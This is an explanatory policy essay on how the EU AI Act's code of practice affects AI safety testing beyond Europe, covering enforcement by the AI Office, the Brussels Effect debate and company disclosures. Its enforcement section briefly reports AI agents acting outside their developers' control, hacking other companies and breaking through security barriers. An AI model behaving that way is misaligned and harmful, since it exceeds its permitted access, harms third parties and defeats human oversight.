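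### One set of safety tests for all markets

The code's assessments legally apply to the EU market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must go through the risk process before releasing a new model there or making a significant update. A company could in principle launch a model in the United States first and do the European assessment later, leaving Americans with a less thoroughly tested product in the meantime.

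The main developers seem to use one process for all markets. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google did so in 2024, well before the EU's code of practice existed. These frameworks were not limited to European releases. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, equated them with the frameworks that the code requires. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This suggests that the company does not have a separate safety programme for Europe.

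The release dates also suggest a single process. If a developer has finished the European assessment by the time it launches a model everywhere on the same day, Americans also get a model that has gone through the assessment. Any flaw the developer fixes in the weights is fixed for them too. However, the EU could not force developers to complete the assessment on time during the months that GovAI studied.

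It is harder to work out how much of this testing the EU caused, because developers that already had frameworks would have tested their models without the code. CSET says the code goes far beyond current industry practice. If so, the EU is responsible for the additional tests and records. Researchers could estimate how much the code added by comparing each company's framework and model reports from before July 2025 with later ones, though new American state laws would complicate the comparison.

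Developers can also share test results unequally. The AI Office receives the full model report, while users elsewhere see only what the company chooses or has to publish. Those users benefit from a better test if it leads the company to fix the model, but they may be unable to check whether the company did so.

### Early enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

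In September, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far.

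A recall would remove a model only from the EU, and Americans could keep using it. An order to reduce a risk might protect them more. If the AI Office told OpenAI to make its agents stop at security barriers, OpenAI would have little reason to keep training a version for other countries that breaks through them. Nobody has yet seen such an order, so this is a prediction.

### Disagreement about a Brussels Effect in AI

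Meyers's *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models would probably follow the EU's rules worldwide instead of building separate models for Europe, because they want as many users as possible and many models improve with more feedback. Meyers expected rules on the uses of AI to have less influence abroad because companies can adapt those uses to each country, citing Apple's decision to delay some AI features in the EU as an example. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) also predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and broadly comply with the Act at home.

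Alex Engler, whose view Crum summarises, expected more variation. He thought the Act would have some global impact, but that many companies could separate their European operations, get around some requirements or push for lenient enforcement. He and Meyers disagree less than it seems, because Meyers was writing about the model and Engler largely about companies' wider operations, which a developer can vary by region without changing the model's weights. The feedback argument is weaker than the argument from training costs, since a company can learn from users in several regions even if their versions have different filters.

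Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, doubts that the EU has as much influence over AI as it had over online shopping and social media. Many governments now want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and the United States and China treat AI as a national rivalry. These are good reasons to doubt that other countries will copy the EU's AI Act, but weaker reasons to expect separate versions from OpenAI or Google, whose training costs don't depend on what governments think of the EU. However, if more countries support a national developer, as China does, more companies will be able to do what Apple did with Alibaba.

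Crum also notes that the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves much of their content open, so a company can adopt the EU's procedure everywhere and still decide for itself which risks are acceptable. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread but worry that its weaknesses will spread too. They argue that the Act treats AI like a product that might injure someone, which works poorly for harms to rights such as privacy and equality. If they are right, the Act's spread could add paperwork in other countries without giving people there much more protection.

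### What companies say about the Act

A 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation covered what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the companies with a framework, 53% mentioned the AI Act, and 47% of those that did had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels Effect, though "not yet broad-based".

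The 47% sounds large until one works out how many companies it represents:

- 13% of 2,973 is about 386 companies with a framework;
- 53% of 386 is about 205 that mention the Act;
- 47% of 205 is about 96 outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample.

American companies made up 35% of the last group, which is about 34 companies. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sample is based outside the EU. If it were 80%, for example, about 4% of non-European companies would mention the Act, compared with 18% of European ones.

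A company headquartered outside the EU is not exempt from the Act if people use its AI systems in the EU, although Hajdari writes that the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the 96 companies may therefore be complying with a law that applies to them. The study would show spread only if they also applied the rules to customers elsewhere, which a mention in a company report can't establish. Companies may also do much less than their reports say. Only 12.4% of the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

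*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the same analysis to argue that global companies may find separate systems of AI governance too complex and legally risky. This is plausible for internal procedures, and it fits the finding that firms with European staff were more likely to extend European privacy terms to Americans. The article also accepts that some American companies have made Europe-specific versions of their products.

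### A customer without a regulator's powers

Few customers could match the EU's bargaining position. Meyers reports that Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. He adds that an online service can't make up for leaving Europe by selling more elsewhere, because it can already reach users in those markets.

This rough calculation treats revenue as profit and assumes that the vendor can't build a separate version, so it must either change its product for everyone or give up the revenue at stake. A company that earns 22% of its revenue in Europe would accept the change as long as it cost less than 28% of its revenue from everywhere else (22/78). For the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, the limit would have been about 2%. A customer can therefore get only fairly cheap changes made to a general product, even when the vendor can't build a separate one.

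A regulator's rules also apply to the vendor's competitors, so no developer loses customers to a rival that skipped a required test. The AI Office can investigate after the sale too, using complaints and whistleblower reports, while a customer usually learns only what its contract entitles it to know.

Customers can still use what a regulator has already obtained. A bank or a ministry could ask for the model report that the developer wrote for the AI Office, with trade secrets removed, or buy only from companies that have signed the safety chapter. A signatory has already done most of the work, so meeting such a request would take little effort and add little protection for anyone else. Such requests could change more at a developer that has not signed, such as Meta, if enough customers made them.

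The customer could also use its contract to cover the case that the code leaves open, by requiring the developer to finish its risk assessment before releasing the model in any country, not only in the EU. A developer that already launches its models everywhere on the same day would lose almost nothing by agreeing, and its users outside the EU would no longer depend on same-day launches continuing.
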